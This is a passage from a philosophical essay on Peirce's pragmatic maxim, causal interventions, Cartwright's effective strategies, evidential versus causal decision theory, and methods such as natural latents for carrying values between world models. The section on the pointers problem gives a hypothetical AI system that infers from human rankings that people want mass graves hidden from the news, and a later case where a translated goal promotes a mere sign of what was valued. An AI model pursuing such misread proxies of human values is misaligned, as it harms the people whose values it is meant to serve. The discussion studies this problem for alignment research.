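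Haack quotes an example from about 1902 in which Peirce defines lithium by a recipe. The recipe is to find a hard, glassy mineral that turns a flame crimson, then grind, melt, dissolve and electrolyze it to get a pinkish-silver metal that floats on gasoline. Whatever that metal is made of is lithium. Haack takes Peirce to mean that such a list of conditionals is never complete. The word "lithium" gained some meaning when doctors found that lithium helps people with manic depression.

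On this view, models can come to differ in meaning when somebody finds a new way to act. Models B and C, for example, agree about walking but disagree about the pill that guarantees good sleep. Before anyone thought of such a pill, they might have agreed about every known procedure.

Peirce also said in 1905 that the meaning of a statement has to be usable in every situation and for every purpose, so whether two models differ in meaning does not depend on what the person comparing them wants. A resident who enjoys walking and doesn't care about sleep should walk whether A or B is true. But someone who wanted to sleep well could still need to know which is true, and for Peirce that is enough to give the models different meanings.

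Schmidt (2020), in *Peirce's Maxim of Pragmatism*, collected 61 of Peirce's formulations of the maxim. The one nearest to the action criterion dates from 1903. According to it, two ideas can differ in import only so far as one of them, combined with other ideas and intentions, "might conceivably modify our practical conduct differently" from the other. Like the action criterion, this is a rule for comparing two things, and it makes a possible difference in action necessary for a difference in import.

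But the 1903 version is about how people would behave, while the action criterion is about what would result from their behaviour. Schmidt thinks this distinction is important because, he argues, Peirce places the meaning of an idea in the deliberate conduct of the person who holds it, not in how the object behaves. Peirce's own formulations give some support to each side. In one from 1907, he says the "kernel of pragmatism" is that a thing with a given property would, in some conceivable circumstances, behave differently from a thing without it. In another from the same year, he writes that experiences are the object of an idea rather than its meaning.

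The two versions lead to the same conclusion about models A and B. Suppose a resident who wants good sleep could choose a treatment that works 70% of the time and takes as much effort as walking. A resident who believes A would prefer to walk, since A gives walking a 90% chance of success, while one who believes B would prefer the treatment, since B gives walking only a 50% chance. Whenever two models give an outcome different chances under some action, an alternative with a chance in between will make people who want that outcome choose differently depending on which model they believe.

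### Where the maxim and verificationism part

*Verificationism* is the view that a sentence has meaning only if some experience could confirm or disconfirm it. The logical positivists, a group of early twentieth-century philosophers, used it to dismiss most of metaphysics. Atkin notes that many people see Peirce's maxim as an early version of verificationism. The two are similar, since Peirce expected his maxim to show that almost all traditional metaphysics is either gibberish or absurd. Jackman, in *James's Pragmatic Maxim and the "Elasticity" of Meaning*, adds that Peirce's 1878 discussion of transubstantiation reads like verificationism because Peirce considers only what the senses could detect.

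The philosopher William James, who made pragmatism famous, drew the opposite conclusion from the same example. He thought it would make a tremendous difference if the wafer had really become divine, even though nobody could see or taste the change. He did not say exactly what the difference was, but Jackman describes part of it. Catholics keep leftover consecrated wafers in a special container instead of throwing them away, and bow to the altar where the wafers may be. The two churches expect the same sensations but call for different behaviour.

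James's verdict shows that pragmatism and the action criterion are alike only up to a point. If differences in conduct are enough, a doctrine can have its own meaning even though no experiment would come out differently if it were true. The action criterion is closer to Peirce here. Whatever anyone did to a consecrated wafer, the result would be the same under both doctrines, so they do not differ in anything a value could refer to.

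Atkin sees a similar danger in Peirce's later work. If any possible practical effect counts as part of a claim's meaning, the meaning of "God is real" might include the fact that believers who expect the second coming of Christ avoid sin. That effect comes from holding the belief and would be the same if the belief were false. The action criterion excludes such effects because it compares only the results that the models predict for interventions.

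Peirce and the verificationists disagree more directly about would-bes. Atkin suggests that a positivist like Rudolf Carnap would have been uncomfortable with real possibilities that never come about, and that Peirce would have thought the positivists did not take possibility seriously enough. In the 1905 article, Peirce has an imaginary critic ask why he bases meaning on experiments when people who patiently observe nature learn so much more from it. He replies that he wants to know how a statement bears on someone's purposes, not which sensations go with its words. Peirce never had to choose between the predictive criterion and the action criterion, but this answer suggests he would have preferred the action criterion.

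### Three ways to read the maxim

For models A and B, "effects" in Peirce's maxim could mean at least three things: what people will in fact experience, what they can predict without acting, or what would happen if someone acted. Whether the models differ in meaning under the maxim depends on which reading we use and on whether anyone ever intervenes.

| What counts as an effect | Someone runs a trial | Nobody ever intervenes |
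|---|---|---|
| What people will in fact experience | A and B differ | A and B merge |
| What people can predict without acting | A and B merge | A and B merge |
| What would happen if someone acted | A and B differ | A and B differ |

The middle row shows the predictive criterion, under which A and B count as the same because they fit the survey equally well. A trial doesn't change this, because people can't predict its results without acting.

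The top row fits what Peirce said about the diamond in 1878. If a researcher picks 100 residents at random and persuades them all to walk, about 90 will sleep well if A is true and about 50 if B is true, so the models differ in what somebody will experience. If nobody ever runs such a trial, the models don't differ in what anyone will experience.

This result is awkward for anyone making a decision. Suppose only one resident will ever consider taking up walking. To decide, the resident has to compare the expected utility of walking with that of not walking, but will do only one of them. If the resident decides against walking, then on this reading A and B never differed, even though the decision depended on which of them was true. Anyone who chooses by comparing actions has to give some meaning to the results of actions they will not take.

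The bottom row, which matches Peirce's view in 1905, avoids this. A and B disagree about $do(X=1)$ whether or not anyone in the town ever changes their habits. But Peirce set a limit in another 1905 formulation that Schmidt reproduces, where he calls a possibility that could never become actual a "nullity". What the maxim implies about A and B therefore depends heavily on which actions count as conceivable.

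### Is this verificationism with experiments added?

People observe the results of actions. If nine out of ten residents sleep well after a researcher persuades them to walk, someone has to watch them or ask them to find that out. So a critic could say that Peirce only reminded verificationists to include experiments among their observations.

The critic is right as far as the trial goes. If we add a variable $F$ to the survey, which equals 1 for residents whom a researcher picked at random and persuaded to walk, and 0 for everyone else, models A and B predict different data. The probability that exactly nine of ten persuaded residents sleep well is about 0.39 in A and 0.01 in B, so this result is about 40 times as likely if A is true. A verificationist can count it as strong confirmation of A. Verificationists therefore don't have to accept the predictive criterion, a narrower doctrine that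 admits only what people see when nobody interferes.

The case in which nobody intervenes is different. The share of persuaded residents who sleep well is

$$P(Y=1 \mid F=1) = \frac{P(Y=1, F=1)}{P(F=1)}$$

and if nobody ever persuades anyone, this is zero divided by zero. More data of the same kind will not help. But $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ still has a value in each model, because it comes from the equations and not from a count of cases.

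A verificationist could respond by including the observations that people *would* make if they ran the trial. This distinguishes model A from model B, but it also accepts the would-bes that Peirce insisted on in 1905. The verificationist and Peirce then agree about the two models, and the important question is whether meaning can depend on what would happen in an experiment that nobody runs, rather than what we call their position.

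### Does "if one acted" already assume causes?

The trial is informative only because the researcher chose people at random. If the researcher had persuaded only people who already slept well to walk, all of them would sleep well in model B too, even though walking has no effect on sleep in that model. So we have to say which ways of getting people to walk count as interventions, and this is difficult without the idea of a cause. Even "getting someone to walk" means causing them to walk. If "walking causes good sleep" means that good sleep would become more likely if someone intervened on walking, the explanation seems circular.

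Pearl's notation does not remove the problem, because the equations behind it already state what depends causally on what.

James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), accepts that the account is circular in this sense but argues that the circle does no harm. He defines an intervention on walking, with respect to sleep, by four conditions: it must cause the person to walk, override whatever usually decides whether they walk, affect sleep, if at all, only through walking, and be independent of other causes of sleep, such as street noise. All four conditions are causal, but none refers to whether walking affects sleep. A researcher who doesn't know whether A or B is true can still make sure that a coin toss decided whom to persuade to walk, and that the persuading itself kept nobody awake. The researcher needs some causal knowledge to learn more, but doesn't need to know already whether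 walking affects sleep.

Woodward does not try to reduce causation to something else. He also gives people no special role, since a natural event that meets the conditions is an intervention too.

In *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), Peter Menzies and Huw Price argue that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. Although "bringing about" sounds like another word for causing, they argue that people can understand it before they have a general idea of cause, because from early childhood they have direct experience of doing one thing to get another. Menzies and Price compare this with colour. Explaining "red" as the way a thing looks to normal people in normal light isn't harmfully circular, because we can teach someone what looking red is by showing them examples.

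Peirce sometimes wrote in much the same spirit. In a 1906 formulation that Schmidt includes, he wrote that all reasoning depends on the idea that if we exert our will in certain ways, we will have certain perceptions whether we like it or not.

This approach has difficulty with an experimenter who sets a barometer's needle to match the air pressure. The experimenter has the full experience of acting and sees storms follow, but has no effect on the weather. Menzies and Price ask us to judge the probabilities as if the free act had no earlier history, which would break its connection with the pressure. It is hard to see how this differs from imagining an intervention in Pearl and Woodward's sense, in which someone cuts the needle off from its usual causes.

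Philosophers still disagree about whether the experience of acting can explain causation without relying on other causal ideas, and about whether causes depend on agents at all. If causation is like colour, it depends partly on creatures like us. On Woodward's account, low pressure would cause storms even on a planet where nothing had ever acted.

The action criterion doesn't need an answer. We apply it to two models that already contain causal equations, by checking whether some intervention has different results in them. It would not work as a definition of "cause" for someone who didn't already have the idea, and a defender of the predictive criterion could reject the idea and insist that talk of causes is just talk of correlations. But that person would still have to decide whether to walk, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that we cannot tell which strategies work from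 correlations alone.

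## Must an agent that acts know causes, or would correlations do?

Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, starts from a letter she received from TIAA, a company that sold insurance to college teachers. The company admitted that a TIAA policy would not make her live longer, but added that its customers live longer, on average, than customers of ordinary insurers. Both statements can be true, because if college teachers are healthier than most people, TIAA policies will be correlated with long lives even though the policies do nothing for anyone's health.

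Cartwright calls a strategy effective if following it would make the goal more likely, and she treats this as a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes or theories. French canal builders in Central America found that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria from spreading and that burying contaminated blankets was useless. Both facts would have been true even if the builders hadn't cared about malaria.

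Nancy Cartwright distinguishes *laws of association*, which give how often things occur together, from *causal laws*, which concern what makes things happen. Bertrand Russell had argued that there are only laws of association, and that causal principles can't be derived from them. Cartwright accepts the second claim but rejects the first. She thinks we need causal laws because without them there would be no difference between spraying oil on swamps, which helps stop the spread of malaria, and burying contaminated blankets, which doesn't.

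### Why the frequencies are not enough

The simplest way to do without causes is to call a strategy effective if the goal is more common among people who follow it. The TIAA policy passes this test but doesn't work. The test can also recommend something harmful. Cartwright imagines a population in which smoking causes heart disease but smokers exercise much more than other people. These invented numbers show what can happen:

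| | Smokers with heart disease | Non-smokers with heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| People who don't | 6 of 20 (30%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | 14 of 100 (14%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |

Suppose smokers have less heart disease than non-smokers overall, but more of it both among people who exercise and among people who don't. This would be an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association in a whole population vanishes or reverses in every part of it.

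Cartwright's solution is to compare people who are alike in all the other causes of the goal. Let $K_1, K_2, \dots$ be the possible combinations of those other causes. A strategy $S$ is effective for a goal $G$ if

$$\sum_j P(G \mid S, K_j)\,P(K_j) \;>\; \sum_j P(G \mid K_j)\,P(K_j)$$

Every probability in this formula is an ordinary one, which we could estimate by counting. We need causal knowledge to choose the $K_j$. If we leave out a cause, such as exercise, smoking can look healthy. If we include something that isn't a cause, we can also get the wrong answer, because splitting a population by an irrelevant factor can reverse an association.

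The graduate school at Berkeley, for example, rejected a larger share of women than of men, and critics accused it of discrimination. Researchers found that in most of its 85 departments women had about the same chance of admission as men, or a better one. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Cartwright points out that this pattern of applications works as a defence only because applying to a crowded department causes rejection. If the difference had vanished when the researchers grouped applicants by how well they could roller-skate, nobody would have accepted that as a defence.

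Cartwright argues that misleading correlations, such as one with roller-skating, can pass any statistical test we are willing to impose, and can stay stable over time and across random samples. She is responding to the objection that such a correlation would be a fluke of the sample, and that irrelevant factors make no difference in the true probabilities. Anyone who wants to dismiss these correlations as "false" needs a way to identify them without relying on knowledge of the causes.

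By Cartwright's formula, walking is effective in model A, where walking improves sleep, but not in model B, where sleep leads to walking. In A, the only other influence on sleep is the noise $N$, which is unrelated to walking. Holding $N$ fixed leaves walkers with a 0.9 chance of good sleep, compared with 0.5 for everyone. In B, the background input $U$ determines how well someone sleeps. Once we hold $U$ fixed, walkers sleep no better than anyone else, and both sides of the formula equal 0.5. The two models produce the same survey table, but the factors to hold fixed are different. Cartwright says that two worlds could share all their laws of association and still have different causal laws, and models A and B are a small example of this, limited to one survey.

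### Cartwright's correction and a Humean reply

Thirty years later, Cartwright (2009), in *How To Do Things With Causes*, kept her conclusion but called her argument for it badly flawed. The formula shows whether $S$ causes $G$ when everything else stays the same, but real policies usually change other things too. California halved its class sizes statewide within a short time, which required twice as many teachers and classrooms. There weren't enough good ones, and reading scores did not rise as hoped. Smaller classes may well have helped, but the policy also changed the teachers and classrooms.

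She also thinks that a correlation would be as useful as a causal law if it stayed the same when we acted on it. But to know that the link between walking and sleep would survive a campaign to get people walking, we'd need some information about the results of acting, which the survey doesn't contain.

Cartwright thinks reliable links usually come from a *nomological machine*, her term for a stable arrangement of parts that together produce a regular result. For example, pressing one particular lever makes a car accelerate because of how the car is built, and most other levers have no such effect.

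Hoefer (2003), in *Humean Effective Strategies*, uses this idea against the 1979 argument. *Humeans*, named after David Hume, think that causation consists only of patterns in what happens. Hoefer argues that nomological machines, or mechanisms, explain better than causal laws why some strategies work, so this explanation does not require causal laws as a basic part of the world. He adds that Cartwright's later work is close to this position.

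If he is right, the correlations in the survey still aren't enough to guide action. In *The Third Way on Objective Probability* (2007), Hoefer holds that objective chances depend on the totality of actual events. For a Humean of this kind, the facts that make A or B true of the town could include what happens in people's muscles and brains, and what happened in other towns. The predictive criterion, as applied to A and B, covers only walking and sleep, so a Humean can reject it. Humeans and Cartwright would disagree about two worlds with all the same events, but A and B need not describe such worlds.

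### An agent that goes by correlations

*Evidential decision theory* gives the agent a different instruction. It ranks an act by how good the agent should expect things to be on learning that it had performed the act. With two possible states of the world, $S_1$ and $S_2$, the value of an act $A$ is

$$V(A) = P(S_1 \mid A)\,u(A, S_1) + P(S_2 \mid A)\,u(A, S_2)$$

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an act by what it would bring about and ignores what it merely indicates. The standard case where this conflicts with evidential decision theory is Newcomb's problem. In the version in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023), a transparent box contains \$1,000, and an opaque one contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very good predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted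 that the person would take only that box.

Suppose the million is there with probability 0.9 for people who take one box and 0.1 for people who take both. Then the evidential value of taking one box is \$900,000 and the evidential value of taking both is \$101,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the million is already either there or not, and taking both adds \$1,000 in either case.

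Models B and C turn the walking decision into a problem of the same kind. Walking indicates good sleep but doesn't produce it, and the effort of walking, which subtracts 0.2, plays the part of the \$1,000. An evidential resident computes

$$V(\text{walk}) = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7, \qquad V(\text{don't walk}) = 0.1$$

The survey fixes both numbers, so they are the same in all three models, and this resident always walks. Walking is the right choice if A is true, but it loses 0.2 if B or C is true.

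This is probably the hardest objection to the action criterion. The criterion is meant to capture Peirce's idea that a difference in meaning is a difference in possible conduct, but the evidential resident acts the same way whether A, B or C is true. A critic could say the models differ only for people who already calculate with $P(Y \mid do(X))$, so the criterion assumes causal decision theory.

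Evidentialists have two ways to avoid the loss in B and C, and both of them also weaken the objection.

### Agents that know why they act

The survey covers people who walk for their own reasons. Suppose that in model B good sleep leads people to walk only by making them feel energetic, and that people feel energetic if and only if they sleep well. A resident deciding whether to walk can notice how energetic they feel. If they feel energetic, they certainly sleep well, and walking lowers their expected utility from 1 to 0.8. If they feel tired, walking lowers it from 0 to −0.2. Walking is worse by 0.2 in both cases, so the evidential calculation now agrees with the causal one.

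Philosophers call such a feeling a *tickle*. Once the agent knows about it, the act provides no further evidence about the state of the world, so the tickle *screens off* the act from that state. In model C, working hours screen off the act in the same way, provided that a few people break the pattern so that the conditional probabilities exist. In model A, knowing why one feels like walking does not change the benefit of walking. An evidential resident with enough self-knowledge therefore walks if A is true and stays at home if B or C is true.

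Some agents have no feeling to consult, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has something equivalent, which he called a *metatickle*. He reasoned that whatever causes a rational person's choice must work through their beliefs and desires, so a person who knows these learns nothing relevant from the choice.

Brian Skyrms found a problem with this when he modelled deliberation as a gradual process. Taking one box looks better than taking two only while it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, because \$1,000 is a thousandth of the prize. An undecided agent sees a correlation far above that and leans towards one box. As the agent becomes nearly certain of taking one box, the correlation shrinks below 0.001 and the agent leans back towards two. From many starting points, deliberation gets stuck just short of a decision to take one box.

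Huttegger traces the problem to Skyrms's assumption that the correlation disappears only as the agent becomes certain what it will do. Agents could instead learn about their own inclinations while they are still undecided. If the correlation fades this way and doesn't return, deliberation leads the agent to take both boxes from almost any starting point. For the walking resident the threshold is 0.2 instead of 0.001, so even partial self-knowledge could be enough. Huttegger doesn't think this reconciles the theories in every case. They still conflict when agents doubt that their deliberation fully controls what they do.

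Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, was less convinced by the tickle defence. He argued that a theory of rational choice should also give good advice to people who don't know their own beliefs and desires, and for them the correlation may remain.

### Making the intervention a variable

An evidentialist can also add the act of intervening to the model. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argue that much of the dispute is misplaced, because it depends on the distinction between conditioning on an event, such as walking, and conditioning on an action that brings the event about, such as deciding to walk as the result of an intervention. In a passage Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, they say that both camps can share the same principle of choice. The causal theorist thinks that an intervention occurs when someone decides, and the evidential theorist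 thinks that it doesn't.

In the walking example, the trial variable $F$ does this, once we give it a further value for residents whom researchers get not to walk. The statistician Philip Dawid calls a variable like this a *regime indicator*. Suppose that researchers leave 80% of residents alone and choose the rest at random, getting half of them to walk and half of them not to walk. In model A, sleep depends only on walking, so the joint distribution is

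$$P_A(f, x, y) = P(f)\,P(x \mid f)\,P(y \mid x)$$

In model B, walking depends on both sleep and the researchers, so it is

$$P_B(f, x, y) = P(f)\,P(y)\,P(x \mid y, f)$$

With numbers:

| Researchers | Walks | Sleeps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave resident alone | Yes | Well | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Leave resident alone | Yes | Badly | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Leave resident alone | No | Well | 0.04 | 0.04 |
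| Leave resident alone | No | Badly | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Get resident to walk | Yes | Well | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Get resident to walk | Yes | Badly | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Get resident not to walk | No | Well | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Get resident not to walk | No | Badly | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The models still agree about the first four rows, which are the old survey scaled down to 80% of the town, but they disagree about the last four. Verma and Pearl's rule gives the same result without any numbers, because the graph of A is now a chain, $F \rightarrow X \rightarrow Y$, while the graph of B contains an unshielded collider, $F \rightarrow X \leftarrow Y$.

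An evidential resident who regards the decision as an intervention can condition on $F$ instead of $X$. For someone researchers got to walk, the chance of good sleep is $0.09/0.10 = 0.9$ in A and $0.05/0.10 = 0.5$ in B. These are ordinary conditional probabilities, yet they match the causal theorist's figures. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber defends the general claim that the probabilities after an intervention can be treated as conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

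The table still depends on causal assumptions. We filled in the last four rows by assuming that what the researchers did met Woodward's conditions for an intervention. The original survey alone would not have been enough to fill them in. With the results of a real trial, we could fill them in by counting, but we would still need to know that the trial met those conditions.

*Interventionist Decision Theory Without Interventions* (Schwarz, 2017) raises further doubts about treating decisions as interventions. A robot whose program and circumstances fully determine its choices still has choices to make, but nothing sets them independently of their usual causes, as an intervention would. Conversely, random electrical fluctuations in someone's muscles could count as interventions in the technical sense, although nobody controls them.

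Schwarz's last objection, which he credits to Stern, works even if every decision is an intervention. Suppose a resident is certain that walking has no effect on sleep, but doesn't know which of two kinds of town they live in. In one kind, 90% of people who consider walking choose to walk, and 90% of people sleep well. In the other, both figures are 10%. Within each kind of town, choosing to walk and sleeping well are independent.

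If the resident at first thinks both kinds equally likely, choosing to walk is evidence for the first kind and raises its probability to 0.9. The chance of good sleep, given that choice, is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

Given a choice not to walk, it is 0.18. The resident would therefore walk to sleep better despite being certain that walking doesn't help. Conditioning on an intervention removes the correlation within each causal model, but not the correlation that comes from being unsure which model is true.

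### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's version of causal decision theory avoids this mistake. A *dependency hypothesis* is a complete account of how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend on what the agent does now. In Lewis's example, he can brush a cat named Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce can purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. One hypothesis is that Bruce won't purr no matter what Lewis does. Since each of the three acts could have any of three results, there are $3^3 = 27$ hypotheses of this kind.

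The agent works out how good each act would be if a given hypothesis were true, then averages over the hypotheses:

$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\,V(A \text{ and } K)$$

The weights $P(K)$ are the probabilities the agent gives the hypotheses without assuming any particular act. An act can be evidence about which hypothesis is true, but that evidence doesn't count in favour of the act. In the example of the two kinds of town, each kind keeps a weight of 0.5. Walking is then worth 0.3 and not walking 0.5, so the resident stays at home.

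For the original walking decision there are two acts and two results, which makes four hypotheses. The three models give them these probabilities:

| The resident would sleep well... | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they walked | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only if they didn't walk | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either way | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In neither case | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hypotheses with nonzero probability in A have zero probability in B and C, and vice versa. Causal theorists can therefore distinguish A from B before they calculate any utility. B and C coincide in the table because it covers only acts that change walking.

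Schwarz concludes that causal models are useful in decision theory for writing down dependency hypotheses, and that the idea of an intervention is then unnecessary. In B, for example, we can treat "this resident sleeps well anyway" and "this resident sleeps badly anyway" as separate hypotheses. Within each hypothesis, walking is no longer evidence of how well the resident sleeps, so an ordinary conditional probability is enough. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, views interventions more favourably and develops Glymour and Meek's proposal.

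### What both camps can accept

Evidentialists can use the same table. Huttegger notes that causal and evidential decision theory both let an agent assign probabilities to states of the world, which for Lewis are dependency hypotheses, and that both allow acts to be evidence about those states. They differ over which probabilities should guide the choice. In model B, the probability that a resident would sleep well whether or not they walked is 0.5, and it rises to 0.9 once we learn that they walk. The causal theorist uses 0.5 and the evidential theorist uses 0.9.

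An evidential resident without any tickle thus gives walking a value of 0.7 in both A and B. In A, this is because walking is likely to improve the resident's sleep, while in B it is because walking is a sign that the resident already sleeps well. Someone who switched from A to B would change their mind about what walking does, even if they kept walking.

In other choices, an evidential decider would act differently depending on which model was true. Suppose a town official can persuade every resident to walk, and the official's decision has no connection with how well anyone sleeps. The decision then gives no evidence about who already sleeps well, so even by the evidential rule the official should expect 90% of residents to sleep well after the campaign if A is true, and 50% if B is true. Assuming the campaign changes nothing else that affects sleep, it would raise the town's average utility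 from 0.4 to 0.7 if A is true and lower it to 0.3 if B is true.

Under both causal and evidential decision theory, an official should run the campaign if she believes model A and should not if she believes model B. So the objection that the action criterion presupposes causal decision theory fails, at least for these two models. This conclusion is an inference from the two theories' rules of choice, and it fits Cartwright's 1979 observation that ordinary conditional probabilities are good enough when a strategy is not correlated with other causes of the goal.

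The agreement depends on the official having a causal model, or something that serves the same purpose. The survey alone is consistent with both 90% and 50%. An official who distrusted all causal claims could still use correlations, but only ones from towns where somebody had already run such a campaign for reasons unrelated to how well people slept.

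## Do methods that carry values between world models by matching predictions merge the two?

Suppose a resident who has long believed model A becomes convinced that model B is right. The resident's goal, good sleep without too much effort, was part of the old model and now has to mean something in the new one. This is easy for a person, because both models contain variables called "walks" and "sleeps well". Models that a program has learned from data may have no such labels, so several methods find which parts correspond by comparing the models' predictions. Since A and B predict the same survey results, these methods could treat them as one model.

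### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* explains why such a method is needed. People value things like trees, cars and the happiness of others. In a world model, these are mostly *latent variables*, which the agent infers rather than observes directly. Someone can want a stranger they will never meet to be happy, not just to look happy. But that value is defined inside the person's own model, which can be wrong. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy them. The problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables that a person's values are about.

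A mistake here could be serious. In one of the essay's examples, an AI system shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a low rank to worlds where they notice mass graves in news photographs, and the system concludes that they want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead would help only if they could foresee the results, and some actions may not fit their world models at all. Observing people's behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because their choices don't show how much they care about those they can't affect.

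The essay represents a person as an agent who has a causal graph and follows causal decision theory, so the direction of the graph's arrows matters to the agent. Their direction matters much less in the mathematics that Wentworth and Lorell later developed for matching latent variables.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its latent variable $L$ is a function of whatever latent variable $M$ the second agent uses. Let $O_1$ and $O_2$ be two things that both agents observe. The result uses three conditions:

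- *Agreement on observables*: both agents give every combination of $O_1$ and $O_2$ the same probability.
- *Mediation*: $O_1$ and $O_2$ are independent once the latent variable is known, so it fully explains why they are correlated.
- *Redundancy*: either observable is enough to work out the latent variable, so that $L = f_1(O_1) = f_2(O_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. We can find the temperature by measuring either of two distant regions of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the detailed motion of the molecules in the other.

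If the agents agree on the observables and $M$ satisfies mediation, then a natural $L$ is always a function of $M$. This is because $M$ accounts for everything $O_1$ and $O_2$ have in common, which includes $L$, since $L$ can be determined from either one. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that among latent variables that satisfy mediation, only natural ones come with this guarantee. The second agent could use either $O_1$ or $O_2$ as its latent variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, $L$ therefore has to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

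Small errors in mediation and redundancy lead to small errors in the conclusion. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, leaving only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

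Models A and B satisfy agreement on observables because they have the same survey table, but walking and sleep have no exact natural latent between them. We would have to be able to work out such a latent with certainty from either variable alone. Since all four combinations of walking and sleep occur, only a constant qualifies, and a constant can't explain a correlation. An approximate natural latent doesn't help much either. Whether someone walks satisfies mediation exactly, but knowing how they sleep leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, out of a possible 1 bit.

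Having more records solves this problem. Suppose each resident keeps a diary and wears a wrist tracker, and each record correctly shows both walking and sleep. If $O_1$ is the diary and $O_2$ the tracker, the pair $(X, Y)$ is an exact natural latent, since either record reveals it and nothing else connects them. Any other agent that predicts the same records, and can explain why they match, must have variables that determine $X$ and $Y$. The utility function $u = Y - 0.2X$ therefore carries over from A to B without change.

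The argument never uses the direction of the arrow between walking and sleep. Wentworth and Lorell draw graphs with arrows, but in their notation a graph means only that a given distribution can be written as a certain product. The survey table satisfies both $X \rightarrow Y$ and $Y \rightarrow X$, since it can be factored either way. Even a table in which walking and sleep were independent would satisfy both graphs. So A and B are the same model under this method, as they are under the predictive criterion.

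A defender could reply that the method is meant to match variables, not causes. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the aim is to connect the internal structure of one mind to that of another, for example by finding which activations in a neural network correspond to a human concept, so that an AI system could build its goals from such concepts. On this view, the method only has to match "sleeps well" in A with "sleeps well" in B, and the causal arrows come from B. The resident then concludes that walking isn't worth the effort and stays at home.

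This is a good defence for a utility on outcomes, but a value about a causal relation itself would need further argument. The agents also don't have to agree about everything they could observe. They can match their variables using residents whom nobody has persuaded to do anything, and still expect different results from a trial.

But the method can also match the wrong variables. Suppose someone who believes model C wants their neighbours to have regular working hours ($H$), which the survey, the diary and the tracker don't record. They then switch to model A, which has no variable for working hours. In C, people with regular hours always walk and nobody else does, so $H$ can be inferred from either the diary or the tracker alone. The redundancy condition therefore holds, and the theorem guarantees that some function of A's variables corresponds to $H$, but that function is whether the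 neighbour walks.

The original goal and its translation stop matching as soon as someone acts. Persuading a randomly chosen neighbour to walk leaves the chance of regular hours at 0.5 in model C, but in model A it makes the translated goal certain to be met. The person would end up promoting a sign of what they cared about. Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss this case, which is an inference from their theorem. It shows that the problem of matching variables is not always separate from the problem of ignoring causes, because when two variables never differ in observation, it takes an intervention to tell which of them a value was about.

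### Predictive states

Another approach does without latent variables and describes the state of the world purely by what it allows us to predict. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, start from the rule that two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same state if they lead to the same forecast:

$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h')$$

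For example, suppose a device prints 0s and 1s. After a 1 it is equally likely to print either, and after a 0 it always prints a 1. Only the last symbol matters for predicting the next one, so there are two states.

In computational mechanics, the field this comes from, such states are called "causal states", but the rule for constructing them uses only the observational distribution. Suppose a surveyor goes from door to door, asking each resident first whether they walk and then whether they sleep well. This process has three states. In the first, the resident has said that they walk, and the surveyor expects good sleep with probability 0.9. In the second, the resident has said that they don't, and the probability is 0.1. In the third, the resident has answered both questions, and the surveyor moves on to a new resident, for whom the earlier answers don't matter. Models A, B and C all give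 these three states with the same probabilities. If an agent's goals were defined on states like these, they could not depend on which of the three models was true.

The result changes when the forecasts depend on what the agent does. Barnett and Crutchfield extend the rule to processes with inputs, where two histories belong to the same state if they give the same forecast of the outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs:

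$$P(\text{outputs} \mid \text{inputs}, h) = P(\text{outputs} \mid \text{inputs}, h')$$

Suppose the input is whether someone gets a resident to walk, and the output is how well that resident sleeps. Models A and B predict different outputs for the same input, so they are now different processes. B and C are still the same process until someone adds the sleeping pill as another input.

*Predictive state representations*, developed for planning in robots and other agents, make the role of action explicit. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon, 2009) defines a *test* as a sequence of actions and observations, such as "get the resident to walk, then see good sleep". A test succeeds if the agent sees the listed observations when it takes the actions. The state is a list of success probabilities for a set of core tests, from which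 the agent can calculate the probability of every other test. The paper treats the actions in a test as interventions and writes a double bar before them to distinguish intervening from ordinary conditioning. The example test succeeds with probability 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B.

This is close to Peirce's 1905 idea of meaning as the result of an experiment. A test has a success probability even if the agent never runs it.

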